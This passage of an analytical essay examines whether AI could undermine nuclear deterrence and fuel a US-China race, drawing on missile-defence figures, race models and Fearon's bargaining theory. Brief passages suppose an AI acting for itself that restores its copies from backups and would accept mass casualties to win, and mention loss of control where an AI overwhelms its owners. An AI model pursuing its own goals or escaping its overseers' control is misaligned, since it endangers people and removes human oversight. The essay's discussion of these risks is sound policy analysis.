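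Pimpale's partial answer is that the price of components also covers a lot of office work. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to work out which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000 although its parts may cost only a few thousand. A tenfold cut is therefore possible but looks like the optimistic end of the range, especially as Pimpale does not assume any progress in robotics.

Even a tenfold cut in the price of an interceptor would not reverse the cost-exchange ratio in Pimpale's example. The price would fall from $10 million to $1 million, the same as the missile's. Pimpale illustrates a reversal with interceptors that cost $100,000, a hundredfold cut.

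A longer analysis by Pimpale, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, describes the scenario behind these numbers. It is set between 2032 and 2038. Either the United States or China is well ahead in AI, and no other country could plausibly attempt the attack. The AI does most office work and programming but need not be superintelligent. Once its lead is large enough, the leader needs two to five years to build what it still lacks for the attack. Pimpale asks only whether the attack is technically feasible, not whether any government would attempt it.

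Pimpale expected AI systems to complete several-day tasks on their own in the early 2030s. That forecast already looks cautious, since by the end of 2026 the strongest models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The missile defenses are much further away. The United States has 44 interceptors to defend its territory against long-range missiles, and Pimpale gives each a 55 percent chance of hitting its target. The scenario requires thousands more on the ground and about 100,000 in orbit.

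*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* focuses on how quickly weapons technology could advance. Nuclear technology has always advanced slowly enough for rivals to adapt. If the United States had suddenly acquired a modern long-range missile force in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union still relied on bombers, both sides would have been tempted to attack. A superintelligence working on weapons research might create a similar gap by putting one country years or decades ahead.

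The same essay is much more sceptical about missile defence. Because interceptors in orbit keep moving, only a few are within reach of a launch site at any moment. The essay estimates that the United States would need more than 1,600 of them to reliably destroy one North Korean Hwasong-18 missile, and many times more for a modern missile that climbs faster. At that rate, Pimpale's 100,000 interceptors could stop about 60 Hwasong-18s launched together from one area, and far fewer of the missiles a major power would use.

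Missile defense would also be enormously expensive at today's prices. Winter-Levy says the United States is discussing spending about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's long-range missiles but not Russia's. If the cost fell tenfold, to about $17.5 billion a year, the United States could easily afford the system, but it would still protect only against an arsenal the size of North Korea's.

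### Why the attack would probably fail

Rivals would respond as the leader prepared, and many of their countermeasures are cheap. According to Lalwani, a state can hide its mobile launchers by hanging nets over roads or building decoy trucks, and can confuse listening devices by playing recordings of a submarine into the sea. None of this requires AI as good as the leader's. If submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, Fearon notes, the United States, Russia and China could move their missile submarines into Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, where enemy ships could not follow.

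A state facing very good missile defences could also turn to weapons that bypass them. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range, and Fearon thinks fear of American missile defence was part of the reason.

AI would also help the side that is hiding. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* cites RAND researcher Edward Geist, who argues that AI could act as a "fog of war machine" because it makes deception more effective. Geist also thinks combining so much uncertain sensor data may be too hard for any computer, which is a stronger claim than Winter-Levy makes.

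Fearon thinks the biggest obstacle is that nobody can rehearse the attack. Thousands of sensors, weapons and people would have to work together on the first try. If a plan had 100 independent steps, each with a 99 percent chance of working, the chance that all of them would work is only 37 percent. Real plans have backups and can survive some failures, but a single problem can also defeat many parts at once, such as a decoy that fools every sensor. An AI might produce better simulations of the attack, but its owners would have no reliable way to tell that the simulations were better.

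Lalwani asks what a president would do if an AI system reported the locations of all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. The president would have to trust that the system had identified every decoy, including kinds that no one in Washington knew about, and then order the launch of hundreds or even thousands of nuclear weapons based on that belief.

These objections are strongest if AI develops gradually. Winter-Levy says the outcome depends on how quickly a leader turns better AI into military advantage and how quickly its rivals adapt. Nuclear forces adapt slowly. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) points out that the first of America's new Columbia-class submarines, begun in 2020, was not due to be finished until 2031, and Kristensen and Korda report a further delay of about 17 months. The new American land-based missile is at least four years late,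 and Russia's Sarmat missile is more than eight years late.

But the attacker also needs time to build its systems. Even the Trump administration's optimistic estimate for Golden Dome, its planned missile shield, was three years. A rival would see the satellites and interceptors going up and could make decoys in far less time. Advances that rivals cannot see are more worrying. 80,000 Hours' guests think the United States could use AI to get much more out of the intelligence it already collects, without any visible change that would warn others to respond.

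Something like this happened during the Cold War. From the 1960s to the 1980s the US Navy was better at tracking Soviet submarines than most people realised, partly because the Soviet Union was slow to make them quieter. In 1983 a secret American study found that, on generous assumptions, a new missile might destroy all 1,398 Soviet silos. The United States did not attack, but it was never sure it could destroy all of the Soviet Union's nuclear weapons.

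Cheaper hardware alone therefore looks unlikely to make a disarming strike on a major nuclear power reliable. A sudden, secret breakthrough in finding a rival's nuclear weapons is harder to rule out, though the attacker would still have to trust it without having tested it.

### What a 95 percent strike would leave

80,000 Hours' summary of the interview describes a hypothetical first strike that is 95 percent effective. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) gives the latest estimate of China's arsenal, about 620 warheads, of which about 31 would survive such a strike. The Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030, in which case more than 50 would survive.

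| Share of warheads destroyed | China now (620) | China in 2030 (1,000) | Russia now (4,400) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 62 | 100 | 440 |
| 95% | 31 | 50 | 220 |
| 99% | 6 | 10 | 44 |
| 99.9% | fewer than 1 | 1 | 4 |

Today's missile defences would not stop all 31 warheads. Suppose all 44 American interceptors could reach them, no decoys confused the defence, and each interceptor had a 55 percent chance of destroying its target. Eighteen warheads would face one interceptor each and 13 would face two. On average, about 11 would get through.

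If China were attacked by surprise today, it might be able to fire back far fewer warheads immediately than the table suggests. Kristensen and colleagues think that China stores nearly all its warheads apart from their launchers in peacetime. Kristensen and Korda estimate that it had deployed at most 34 with operational forces in January 2026. If five percent of those survived, China would have fewer than two. But in a crisis China would probably disperse its launchers and fit the warheads, so an attacker would have the best odds in peacetime, when it had the least reason to attack. Survival would also be uneven, since one submarine or storage site that escaped could save many warheads.

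A strike that destroys 95 percent of China's warheads is very different from one with a 95 percent chance of destroying them all. If each of the 620 warheads had an independent 5 percent chance of surviving, the chance that none survived would be less than one in a trillion. To have a 95 percent chance of destroying them all, the attacker would need about a 99.992 percent chance of destroying each one.

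*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for when a first strike would look worthwhile to a leader who simply weighed gains against losses:

V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

Here V* is the smallest prize that would justify the attack, π is the chance of disarming the enemy completely, D is the damage from retaliation if the attack fails, and I is a loss the attacker suffers whether or not the attack succeeds. If we ignore I, a 1 percent chance of success requires a prize worth 99 times the damage. At 50 percent the prize must equal the damage, and at 95 percent it need only be worth about a nineteenth of the damage.

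Winter-Levy and Lalwani say that a leader would need nearly 100 percent certainty. This is a judgement about how leaders behave and does not follow from the formula alone. A leader who expected permanent control of the world, or who was convinced that the alternative was permanent subjection, might accept worse odds. But the judgement seems sound for most leaders, because they know what a nuclear attack on their own cities would mean and can only guess at what they would gain by winning an AI race.

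Experts have long disagreed about how many surviving warheads are enough to deter. In the 1960s Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, required the US arsenal to be able to kill a fifth to a quarter of the Soviet population after absorbing an attack. McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to two presidents, wrote in 1969 that real political leaders would regard the loss of even one city to a hydrogen bomb as a catastrophic blunder.

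Most academics are closer to Bundy, and think that destroying 90 percent of a large arsenal achieves nothing useful if the rest can still reach its targets. American policy has long favoured damage limitation, based on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. Its supporters also think that being able to limit damage makes American threats more credible, even if the United States never attacks.

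China's history supports the lower numbers. In 2020 the Pentagon put China's stockpile in the low 200s, so a strike that destroyed 95 percent of it would have left about ten warheads. For decades China apparently considered an arsenal of about that size or smaller enough to deter both superpowers. But neither superpower had a strong enough reason to test it, so this history is weak evidence of how a leader would act if it thought control of the whole world was at stake.

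The answer also depends on who is deciding. Pimpale suggests that authoritarian governments and states already at war might accept losing a city or two. A reader of *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* raised the more extreme case of an AI acting for itself, which could restore its copies from backups and might accept losing 99 percent of its own side if the enemy lost everything. Threatening human cities might not deter such an AI, because deterrence works by threatening things the attacker values.

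### Getting round the deterrent

The state leading in AI might not need to attack outright. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* describes a strategy of many small demands, each too minor to be worth a nuclear war. A state with far better conventional forces could push a rival out of disputed areas, hurt its industry with cyberattacks that are hard to trace, and use propaganda to persuade its elite that resistance is hopeless. This is risky because nobody knows in advance which demand will go too far. A ruler who has accepted many demands may suddenly escalate over something that threatens his own hold on power.

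According to the essay, China would probably keep its deterrent even if the United States reached AGI first, because it has its own AI industry and could use it to protect its forces. Russia has far more warheads but almost no ability to compete in AI, so it might slowly become poor and obsolete until its political system collapsed, as the Soviet Union's did. Smaller nuclear powers would be weaker still, because they have fewer warheads and depend more on trade. On this view, deterrence mainly gives a state time, which is useful only if the state can improve its own AI.

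North Korea is a counterexample, since it has been poor and technologically backward for decades and its government is still in power. But neighbouring China supplies it with coal and food and would not welcome its collapse. If all of Russia's neighbours became immensely richer, Russia might have no such patron, or might have one that demanded obedience in return. Fearon's argument explains why a nuclear state is safe from invasion much better than it explains why that state would keep its influence beyond its borders.

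### Fear of losing the deterrent

Deterrence depends on what leaders believe, so fear of a disarming strike could be destabilizing even if such a strike never becomes possible. Karl Mueller of RAND argues in another chapter of the same volume that expectations about AI matter more for stability than what AI can actually do. *Against racing to AGI* likewise warns that an enemy that merely seems able to find a state's weapons could undermine deterrence. Submarines are a particular worry because they are the hardest forces to destroy. Shanahan writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that AI able to locate them reliably could erode a state's confidence that it can retaliate.

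Fearon thinks it unlikely that a leader would calmly plan a first strike. He worries more about "reciprocal fears" in a severe crisis. When each side thinks that whoever strikes first will suffer less, each has a reason to strike if it expects the other to, and each knows that the other is thinking the same way. Improved counterforce weapons make this worse, even if they would never win a war outright, because they increase the advantage of striking first. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) suggests that a state might also accept a serious risk of nuclear war to stop a rival's AI project before it threatened the state's survival.

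Some measures that protect a deterrent also make accidents more likely. Winter-Levy gives several examples. Launchers that drive faster are harder to hit but crash more often. Submarines that send fewer signals are harder to find but also harder to control. Officers with authority to launch on their own can retaliate after the capital is destroyed, but one of them could also make a terrible mistake.

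Governments might respond by giving AI more control over nuclear weapons. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that faster warfare leaves leaders less time to decide, which could lead some states to let AI make launch decisions. Horowitz (2026) expects the danger to be greatest in states that are least confident in their second strike, because they have more reason to automate in ways that could cause escalation at machine speed. Kristensen and Korda assume that AI in nuclear command systems is now used mostly for supporting work such as maintenance and training, though these systems are too secret for outsiders to be sure.

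China's recent build-up shows how quickly a government's beliefs can change its arsenal, even before AI plays much part. According to Semafor's *China's nuclear thinking has shifted*, the nuclear expert Tong Zhao thinks Beijing expanded its forces largely because it believed China's apparent weakness was encouraging American assertiveness. Rivals also know less about each other's forces than they could. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a replacement, ending the public declarations of deployed weapons made under it. China has never disclosed the size of its arsenal.

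China has loaded more than 100 missiles into new silos and is developing an early-warning system. The Pentagon expects it to keep many of its future warheads at higher readiness. These steps would make the 95 percent strike harder and China less dependent on stored warheads. If China also adopted launch on warning, its leaders might have only minutes to decide whether an alarm was real. Early-warning systems have produced several false alarms.

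## Why would rivals race, and are they racing now?

Chinese leaders see their new silos and early-warning radars as defensive. American planners may see them as preparations for coercion and respond with more missile defence, which gives China a reason to build more missiles. Political scientists call this a security dilemma. One state's efforts to make itself safer make another less safe, the other responds, and both end up worse off even though neither meant to attack. John Herz named the problem in 1950, and Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that it is worst when attack is easier than defence and nobody can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones.

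AI makes the second condition hard to avoid. A model that finds flaws in a country's own software can also find them in an enemy's, and the same data centre can train a medical model or a model that designs weapons. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds that nobody can count AI the way they count planes or missiles, and that tests of its capabilities are imprecise. Two governments could look at the same models and disagree about who is ahead.

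### Why the danger does not slow the race

Economists usually advise a firm to wait if an investment is irreversible and might go badly wrong. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* argues that this advice fails for AGI because the losses from a catastrophe would fall on everyone, whoever caused it. A simple calculation shows why. Suppose a government thinks that AGI has a probability q of ending in catastrophe, at a cost D. It values winning the race at W and losing it at L. If the rival is certain to build AGI otherwise, the government's choices are worth:

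Build it first: (1 − q)W − qD

Let the rival build it: (1 − q)L − qD

The catastrophe term is the same in both lines, so it cancels. Building first is better by (1 − q)(W − L), which is positive for any q below 1. A Lowy Institute commentary calls the result a "suicide region", where both governments know the technology is unsafe but are more afraid of the other getting it first. Fear of being ruled is enough to make a government reason this way, even if it doesn't want to rule anyone.

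The calculation assumes that joining the race leaves q unchanged, which is unlikely if haste makes accidents more common. But even a large increase in q might not stop a frightened government from racing. Suppose it values victory at 100, defeat at 20 and catastrophe at 0. If a careful rival working alone would run a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, letting the rival win is worth 18. A race with even odds of winning is worth 60 if nothing goes wrong, so the government would still race unless racing pushed the risk of catastrophe above 70 percent. The calculation also assumes, more importantly, that the rival will build AGI whatever happens.

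### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety n teams would give up in a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its project then succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

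A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. When e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When the parameter µ is large, skill matters much more than cutting corners on safety. The teams' choices form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that each team picks the safety level that is best for it given what the others choose.

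If nobody knows any team's capability, even their own, and e = 1 and µ = 2, a team that cuts its safety by one percentage point raises its chance of winning by half a point. With one rival, it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases the cut adds a point of risk. That added risk averages half a point, which cancels the gain, so both teams stay fully safe.

With four rivals, the team would have won only a fifth of the time, so it loses only a fifth of a point from the same cut. All five teams therefore keep cutting safety until it reaches 0.4, which makes the chance of disaster 60 percent. In general, the safety level is s = µ/(en), up to a maximum of 1.

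The paper's formulas give these risks of disaster for several cases:

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Importance of skill (µ) | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In the model, less enmity always lowers the risk, and more teams usually raise it. Surprisingly, the risk is always lowest when teams have no information about capability, because a team that does not know where it stands cannot tell whether cutting corners would help it.

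Whether it is more dangerous for teams to know everyone's capability or only their own depends on the other numbers. A team that knows only its own capability cuts corners on safety if it is weak, so the risk of disaster is high only when the winner, and therefore every team, is weak. If all capabilities are public, the leader cuts corners whenever the runner-up is close, and its safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity, e. When skill matters a lot, a close finish is more likely than a field of weak teams, so public information is more dangerous. When skill matters less and enmity is low, as in the last row, public information is safer.

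The present contest is fairly close to the public case, since anyone can compare released AI models. The nearest competitor sets the leader's level of safety, and for the leading American company that competitor is another American company. But the race model leaves out a lot. Its teams cannot see each other's precautions, make agreements or attack one another, and disaster strikes only once, at the end.

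The model may also exaggerate how much safety work slows a developer. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that the effect of safety work on the race is so small that even its direction is uncertain. If so, µ in the model would be high and the risk low. A small effect seems plausible for measures such as testing and reporting, but a pause of several months while AI was rapidly improving itself would set the leader back far more.

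### The case for a democratic lead

If a close rival makes the leader reckless, a larger lead should make it more careful, as Aschenbrenner argued in Situational Awareness in 2024. He thought the greatest danger was a tight race in which democracies and authoritarian states rushed through the period of self-improving AI, each dropping its precautions for fear of the other. With a large lead, the United States could use some of its spare months to work on alignment, which means making AI pursue the goals its developers intend, and then set up an international safety regime from a position of strength.

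The argument for staying ahead is also about freedom. Anthropic warns that if authoritarian governments led in AI, they would shape its rules and use the best models to automate repression. It thinks democracies are well ahead and mainly need to stop helping China catch up. Its chief executive, Amodei, has written that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead. He would be right if China's government would press on whatever the United States did, and every month of lead would then be useful.

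*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that Aschenbrenner assumes too much. China might attack before the United States built superintelligence. If the United States succeeded, it would still have to frighten China into accepting its safety rules or disarm China without unacceptable harm. An American monopoly could also help a dictator take power in the United States. The plan also depends on a government that wants to use its lead to improve safety, and the paper finds little sign of this in the Trump administration.

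There is also no agreement on how big a lead a country needs before it can slow down. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how far ahead was far enough and getting no clear answer. Chinese models had trailed American ones all year, but people still worried about China's engineers, electricity and data.

Qian thinks these worries are mostly misplaced. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States but lacks the advanced chips to turn it into useful computing. If such fears persist regardless of benchmark results, people can always argue against slowing down by saying they must get ahead first.

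### A trap, or a problem of trust

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman accept two assumptions behind the case for racing: that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and act rationally to survive. They do not try to show that either assumption is true, but argue that both lead to the conclusion that states should not race.

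If both are true, an American project would threaten China's survival. China might attack data centres or chip plants before the project was finished, hoping that a limited attack would not bring nuclear retaliation. The United States could avoid this only under one of three conditions:

- China does not understand what is at stake, in which case it is not racing and the United States has no reason to race either.
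- The project stays secret, which is unlikely because satellites can see huge data centres and analysts can track their power use and suppliers.
- China thinks it can win, in which case the race is so close that nobody has time to spare for safety.

Better security against theft does not help much, because China keeps pace if it can steal the research and has more reason to attack if it cannot.

The same assumptions make loss of control more dangerous. An AI that could overwhelm any army could also overwhelm its owners' army. It would give a decisive advantage only if its abilities improved too fast for rivals to respond, and the people trying to control it would have just as little time to react. If they did control it, the few in charge would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies, so the United States could lose its democracy even if it won the race.

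*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, by Matthew Rendall, Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung, also lists three risks, but its first is that the United States might lose. The others are war and loss of control. It is more cautious than *The Manhattan Trap* about predicting war, because leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and would hesitate to attack a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. That would change if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself. Its concern about loss of control centers on the least careful developers, and it cites a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns.

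Supporters of racing usually see the contest as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. *Against racing to AGI* describes this view in order to reject it, arguing that racing makes the rival more likely to race and that its benefits may be smaller than they look. Katzke and Futerman propose a different game, with these payoffs for each state:

| What happens | Payoff |
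|---|---|
| Both hold back | 10 |
| This state races alone | 2 |
| Both race | 1 |
| This state holds back alone | 0 |

Katzke and Futerman call the AI race a trust dilemma, also known in game theory as a stag hunt. A state does best to hold back if it expects its rival to hold back, and to race if it expects its rival to race. Mutual restraint and a race can each last, because neither side gains by changing course alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, racing alone would be worth more to a state than mutual restraint.

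If p is the probability that the rival holds back, restraint has an expected value of 10p and racing has an expected value of 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Restraint is better whenever p is above one in nine, or about 11 percent. Katzke and Futerman conclude that an agreement could work even if checks on compliance were far from perfect.

That conclusion depends heavily on valuing mutual restraint at 10, a number chosen only for illustration. If mutual restraint were worth 3, the order of the payoffs would be the same, but a state would need to be at least 50 percent sure that its rival would show restraint. At 2.2, it would need to be 83 percent sure. Leaders who think a race is only slightly worse than restraint would need almost complete confidence in each other to hold back.

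Katzke and Futerman also assume that states want security more than supremacy. A leader who wanted to rule the world and expected to keep control of the AI would rather race while the rival held back than have both hold back, and that would make the game a prisoner's dilemma again. Neither government can be sure which game the other thinks it is playing.

Rivals need little trust to cooperate on some things. No state gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence, so each has a reason to share what it learns about alignment. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes that during the Cold War the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

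### Is the United States racing?

American leaders talk as if they are in a race. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) recounts that Trump cancelled the basic safety reporting that Joe Biden had required of AI companies, and that six months later the White House published an AI plan titled "Winning the Race". On 13 September 2026, Trump said that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to The Straits Times' *Five ways the US and China clash over AI* (2026). Biden's officials sounded calmer in public, but journalists quoted by Amadori and colleagues said that every private conversation with his top advisers came back to China.

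Most AI funding is private. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power* puts federal spending on non-military AI research at about $3.3 billion in the 2025 fiscal year, compared with more than $109 billion in private AI investment in 2024. Amadori and colleagues quote the view that the actual race to AGI is mainly between American companies, and that many of those who warn loudest about China profit from doing so.

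American companies are racing and their government encourages them, but its conduct has been inconsistent. Washington let Nvidia sell H200 chips to its main rival, and in June 2026 it held back the newest models of two of the country's best companies. A state that believed its survival depended on this race would hardly have done either.

### Is China racing?

China's government is competing hard in AI, but its published plans aim for something other than AGI. Chan (2026), in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, told a committee of the US House of Representatives that Chinese policymakers are not trying to achieve AGI and want to use AI throughout manufacturing, health care, science and government services. Chinese spending is also smaller. Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, plans to invest over $53 billion in three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion on AI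 infrastructure in 2025.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* likewise finds that China is not obviously talking or acting, at least in public, as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. It also finds less secrecy and weaker technology controls than in the nuclear arms race. It quotes the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence was created and spread almost entirely by people linked to the United States.

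Some evidence points the other way. Amadori and colleagues cite a Reuters report that China told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States over security concerns, and the export controls that Beijing proposed in October 2026 suggest it is becoming more protective. DeepSeek and Alibaba both talk of achieving AGI. In June, *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) reported that Chinese developers were trying to close the gap in self-improving AI.

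By November the heads of Chinese laboratories were discussing self-improvement openly. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that the company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies now take AGI seriously but not superintelligence. That may not slow them much, since a company whose model could train better successors would be heading towards superintelligence whether or not it intended to.

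In mid-November the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that in an intelligence explosion AI could develop goals of its own and threaten human survival. The article did not call for slowing down, and some readers took it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

Public evidence suggests that China's companies are trying to catch up with the leading American AI companies, while its government pursues wide use of AI and independence from foreign suppliers. A secret state programme is possible, but China does not have enough advanced chips for a large one.

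Chips also show how the security dilemma could turn this into a race. The United States restricted chip exports to China partly to protect its lead. Chan says the controls slowed Chinese AI but also convinced Beijing to make self-sufficiency in chips a national priority, an effort he compares to the Manhattan Project. Nvidia had at least 90 percent of China's AI chip market before 2023, but by 2025 Chinese chips had nearly 41 percent. If American leaders keep describing AI as a race that only one country can win, Beijing may decide to make superintelligence a national priority too.

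### A contest with no finish line

Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official, thinks neither the United States nor China is likely to win. In *The Myth of the AI Race* (Foreign Affairs, 2026), he argues that the competition is splitting into separate contests over the best models, computing infrastructure, influence over the technology other countries use, and AI in robots, factories and weapons. A lead in one does not automatically bring a lead in the others. He thinks the most plausible result is an "asymmetric" two-power world, in which American companies sell the most advanced AI services while China spreads cheaper models abroad and puts AI into machines.

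The United States and China have different strengths. Kahl estimates that American companies control about 70 percent of the world's AI compute and Chinese companies about 10 percent, but the two countries' best models are already nearly equal on many everyday tasks. Chan reports that Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The Chinese company Unitree said it made more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and China added over 540 gigawatts of power capacity that year.

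In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Kahl and Mitre count at least five races with China, including races to bring AI into the economy and into national security organisations. The writer Dan Wang, quoted by the Lowy Institute, doubts that superintelligence would bring a decisive strategic advantage and sees no race "with a clear end point".

Kahl's forecast has fitted 2026 quite well, but self-improving AI could upset it by turning a lead in models into a lead in chips, robots and factories. China's strength in manufacturing would give it some protection, because even brilliant designs still have to be built.

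A long contest would still be dangerous, and Kahl thinks the United States will have to work with China on shared risks while competing with it. But restraint is easier to sustain in a long contest, because a state that breaks an agreement can expect its rival to respond. The winner of a race for permanent control would not have to fear a response.

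## Why might rivals fight when both would prefer a bargain?

A war between the United States and China would destroy much that both countries value, whoever won. If the two governments could foresee the outcome, they could agree to it without fighting. Fear and mistrust therefore cannot fully explain why sensible governments go to war. An explanation must also include what stops them from reaching a deal that both prefer.

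The political scientist James Fearon set out this puzzle in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). He excluded irrational leaders and leaders who benefit from a war while others suffer for it, because he wanted to know whether rational governments acting in their countries' interests could still end up fighting.

### The deals that beat war

Suppose two states have 100 to divide. The stronger has an 80 percent chance of winning a war, the winner takes everything, and the war costs each side 10. On average, fighting is worth:

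Stronger side: 0.8 × 100 − 10 = 70

Weaker side: 0.2 × 100 − 10 = 10

Every split that gives the stronger side between 70 and 90 is then better than war for both sides. Fearon calls this the bargaining range. If A wins with probability p and the costs of war are c_A and c_B, all as shares of the stakes, the range for A's share runs from p − c_A to p + c_B. Its width is the sum of the two sides' costs, so a more destructive war leaves more room for a deal.

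Fairly weak assumptions are enough to show that some bargain exists that both sides prefer to war. There has to be a true probability of victory, even if nobody knows it. Leaders must not enjoy gambling for its own sake (Fearon names Hitler as a possible exception), and they must be able to divide the stakes finely enough. States can still fail to reach a deal because they hide their strength, cannot trust each other to keep an agreement, or want something that is hard to divide.

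### Private information

If the weaker side in the example wrongly believes that it has a 45 percent chance of winning, it will demand at least 35. The stronger side still wants at least 70, and no split of 100 can satisfy both. They could resolve the disagreement by sharing what they know about their own strength, but each has reasons to lie. A state that exaggerates its strength may get a better deal, and one that hides its strength may win a surprise attack.

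Even when both sides agree on the odds of winning, one may not know how much the other minds fighting. Suppose the stronger side thinks there is an 80 percent chance that war would cost its rival 10, and a 20 percent chance that it would cost only 2. A rival with the lower cost would fight rather than accept less than 18, so the stronger side can safely demand 82 out of 100. Demanding 90 brings a 20 percent risk of war, which is worth only 70 to the stronger side, but the average payoff is 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 70 = 86, so a government that cares only about the average would take the risk.

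Fearon's best historical case is the war between Russia and Japan in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win and refused to make real concessions over Korea and Manchuria. The Japanese chief of staff thought Japan's chances were about even if it attacked immediately. Japan had much better intelligence and knew how far its army had improved. But Russia would not have believed Japanese boasts, and explaining the Japanese plan might have made it ineffective.

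Rivals' AI capabilities are also hard to judge. Outsiders can estimate a data centre's computing power, but they can't tell which algorithms it runs or how capable its unreleased models are. Spies inside a rival's leading project could reduce this uncertainty, so better security against theft might make war by miscalculation slightly more likely.

Simon Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies Fearon's model to a conflict between people and AI systems, but part of the argument also fits two states. AI capabilities are hard to measure and can jump unexpectedly as developers add data and compute. Nobody has fought a war with the weapons AI might produce, so rivals could easily disagree about who would win.

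A real example comes from late 2026, when the American companies Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and data secret, and told the US government. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* of 5 December says that they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards against their models helping to develop new attacks, and that the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public. Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* says that the National Security Agency, the American code-breaking service, asked them to pause the research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency.

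China's government now knows that these weaknesses exist but probably not whether they affect its own military systems. The United States could not easily reassure it, because publishing the details would help attackers everywhere and withholding them would let Beijing assume the worst. Washington also could not bargain with the findings, because China could start replacing the vulnerable systems once it knew which they were. The United States, in turn, does not know whether Chinese researchers have found the same weaknesses and kept quiet. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, arguing in December against slowing such research, pointed out that no one can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories.

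Experts disagree about whether faster AI progress would reduce the danger. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that the long, ambiguous period before AGI is the most dangerous, so a faster and more transparent race could make the world more stable. Miles Brundage replies in effect that speed itself is the danger, because competitors cut corners on safety and security. Kreps's proposal depends heavily on transparency, but the American laboratories are becoming more secretive as they speed up.

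More information does not always favour peace either. Robert Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, illustrates this with the approach to the Second World War. British leaders were very unsure of Hitler's aims in 1938, and war came after they had become more certain, because they had learned that they would rather fight him than satisfy him. A few days before the war began, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that he could see no way of accommodating Hitler's ambitions in the east.

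### When one side is about to become much stronger

Sometimes both sides have complete information and still cannot make a deal. Suppose they divide 100 in each of six rounds, or 600 in total. In the first round, each side would have a 50 percent chance of winning a war, but from the second round on, one side's chance would be 95 percent. If they fight, each side loses 10 once, and the winner takes everything in that round and all later ones.

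If the declining side fights now, it can expect 0.5 × 600 − 10 = 290. To prevent this, the rising side could give it the whole 100 in the first round. But from the second round, the declining side could get only 0.05 × 500 − 10 = 15 by fighting, so the rising side would have no reason to give it more. Peace is therefore worth at most 100 + 15 = 115 to the declining side, so it attacks.

The result would be the same even if the rising side promised generous terms. It would expect 0.95 × 500 − 10 = 465 from a war in the second round, so nobody would believe a promise that left it with less. The declining side could therefore count on at most 35 of the later 500, or 135 including the first round, still far below 290.

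Both would be better off if someone could enforce their promises, since an even split in every round would give each of them 300, compared with 290 from war. This is a commitment problem. As Fearon points out, the declining side attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it does not fear a later invasion.

Powell gives a general condition for when bargaining fails in this way:

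δM₁(t + 1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)]

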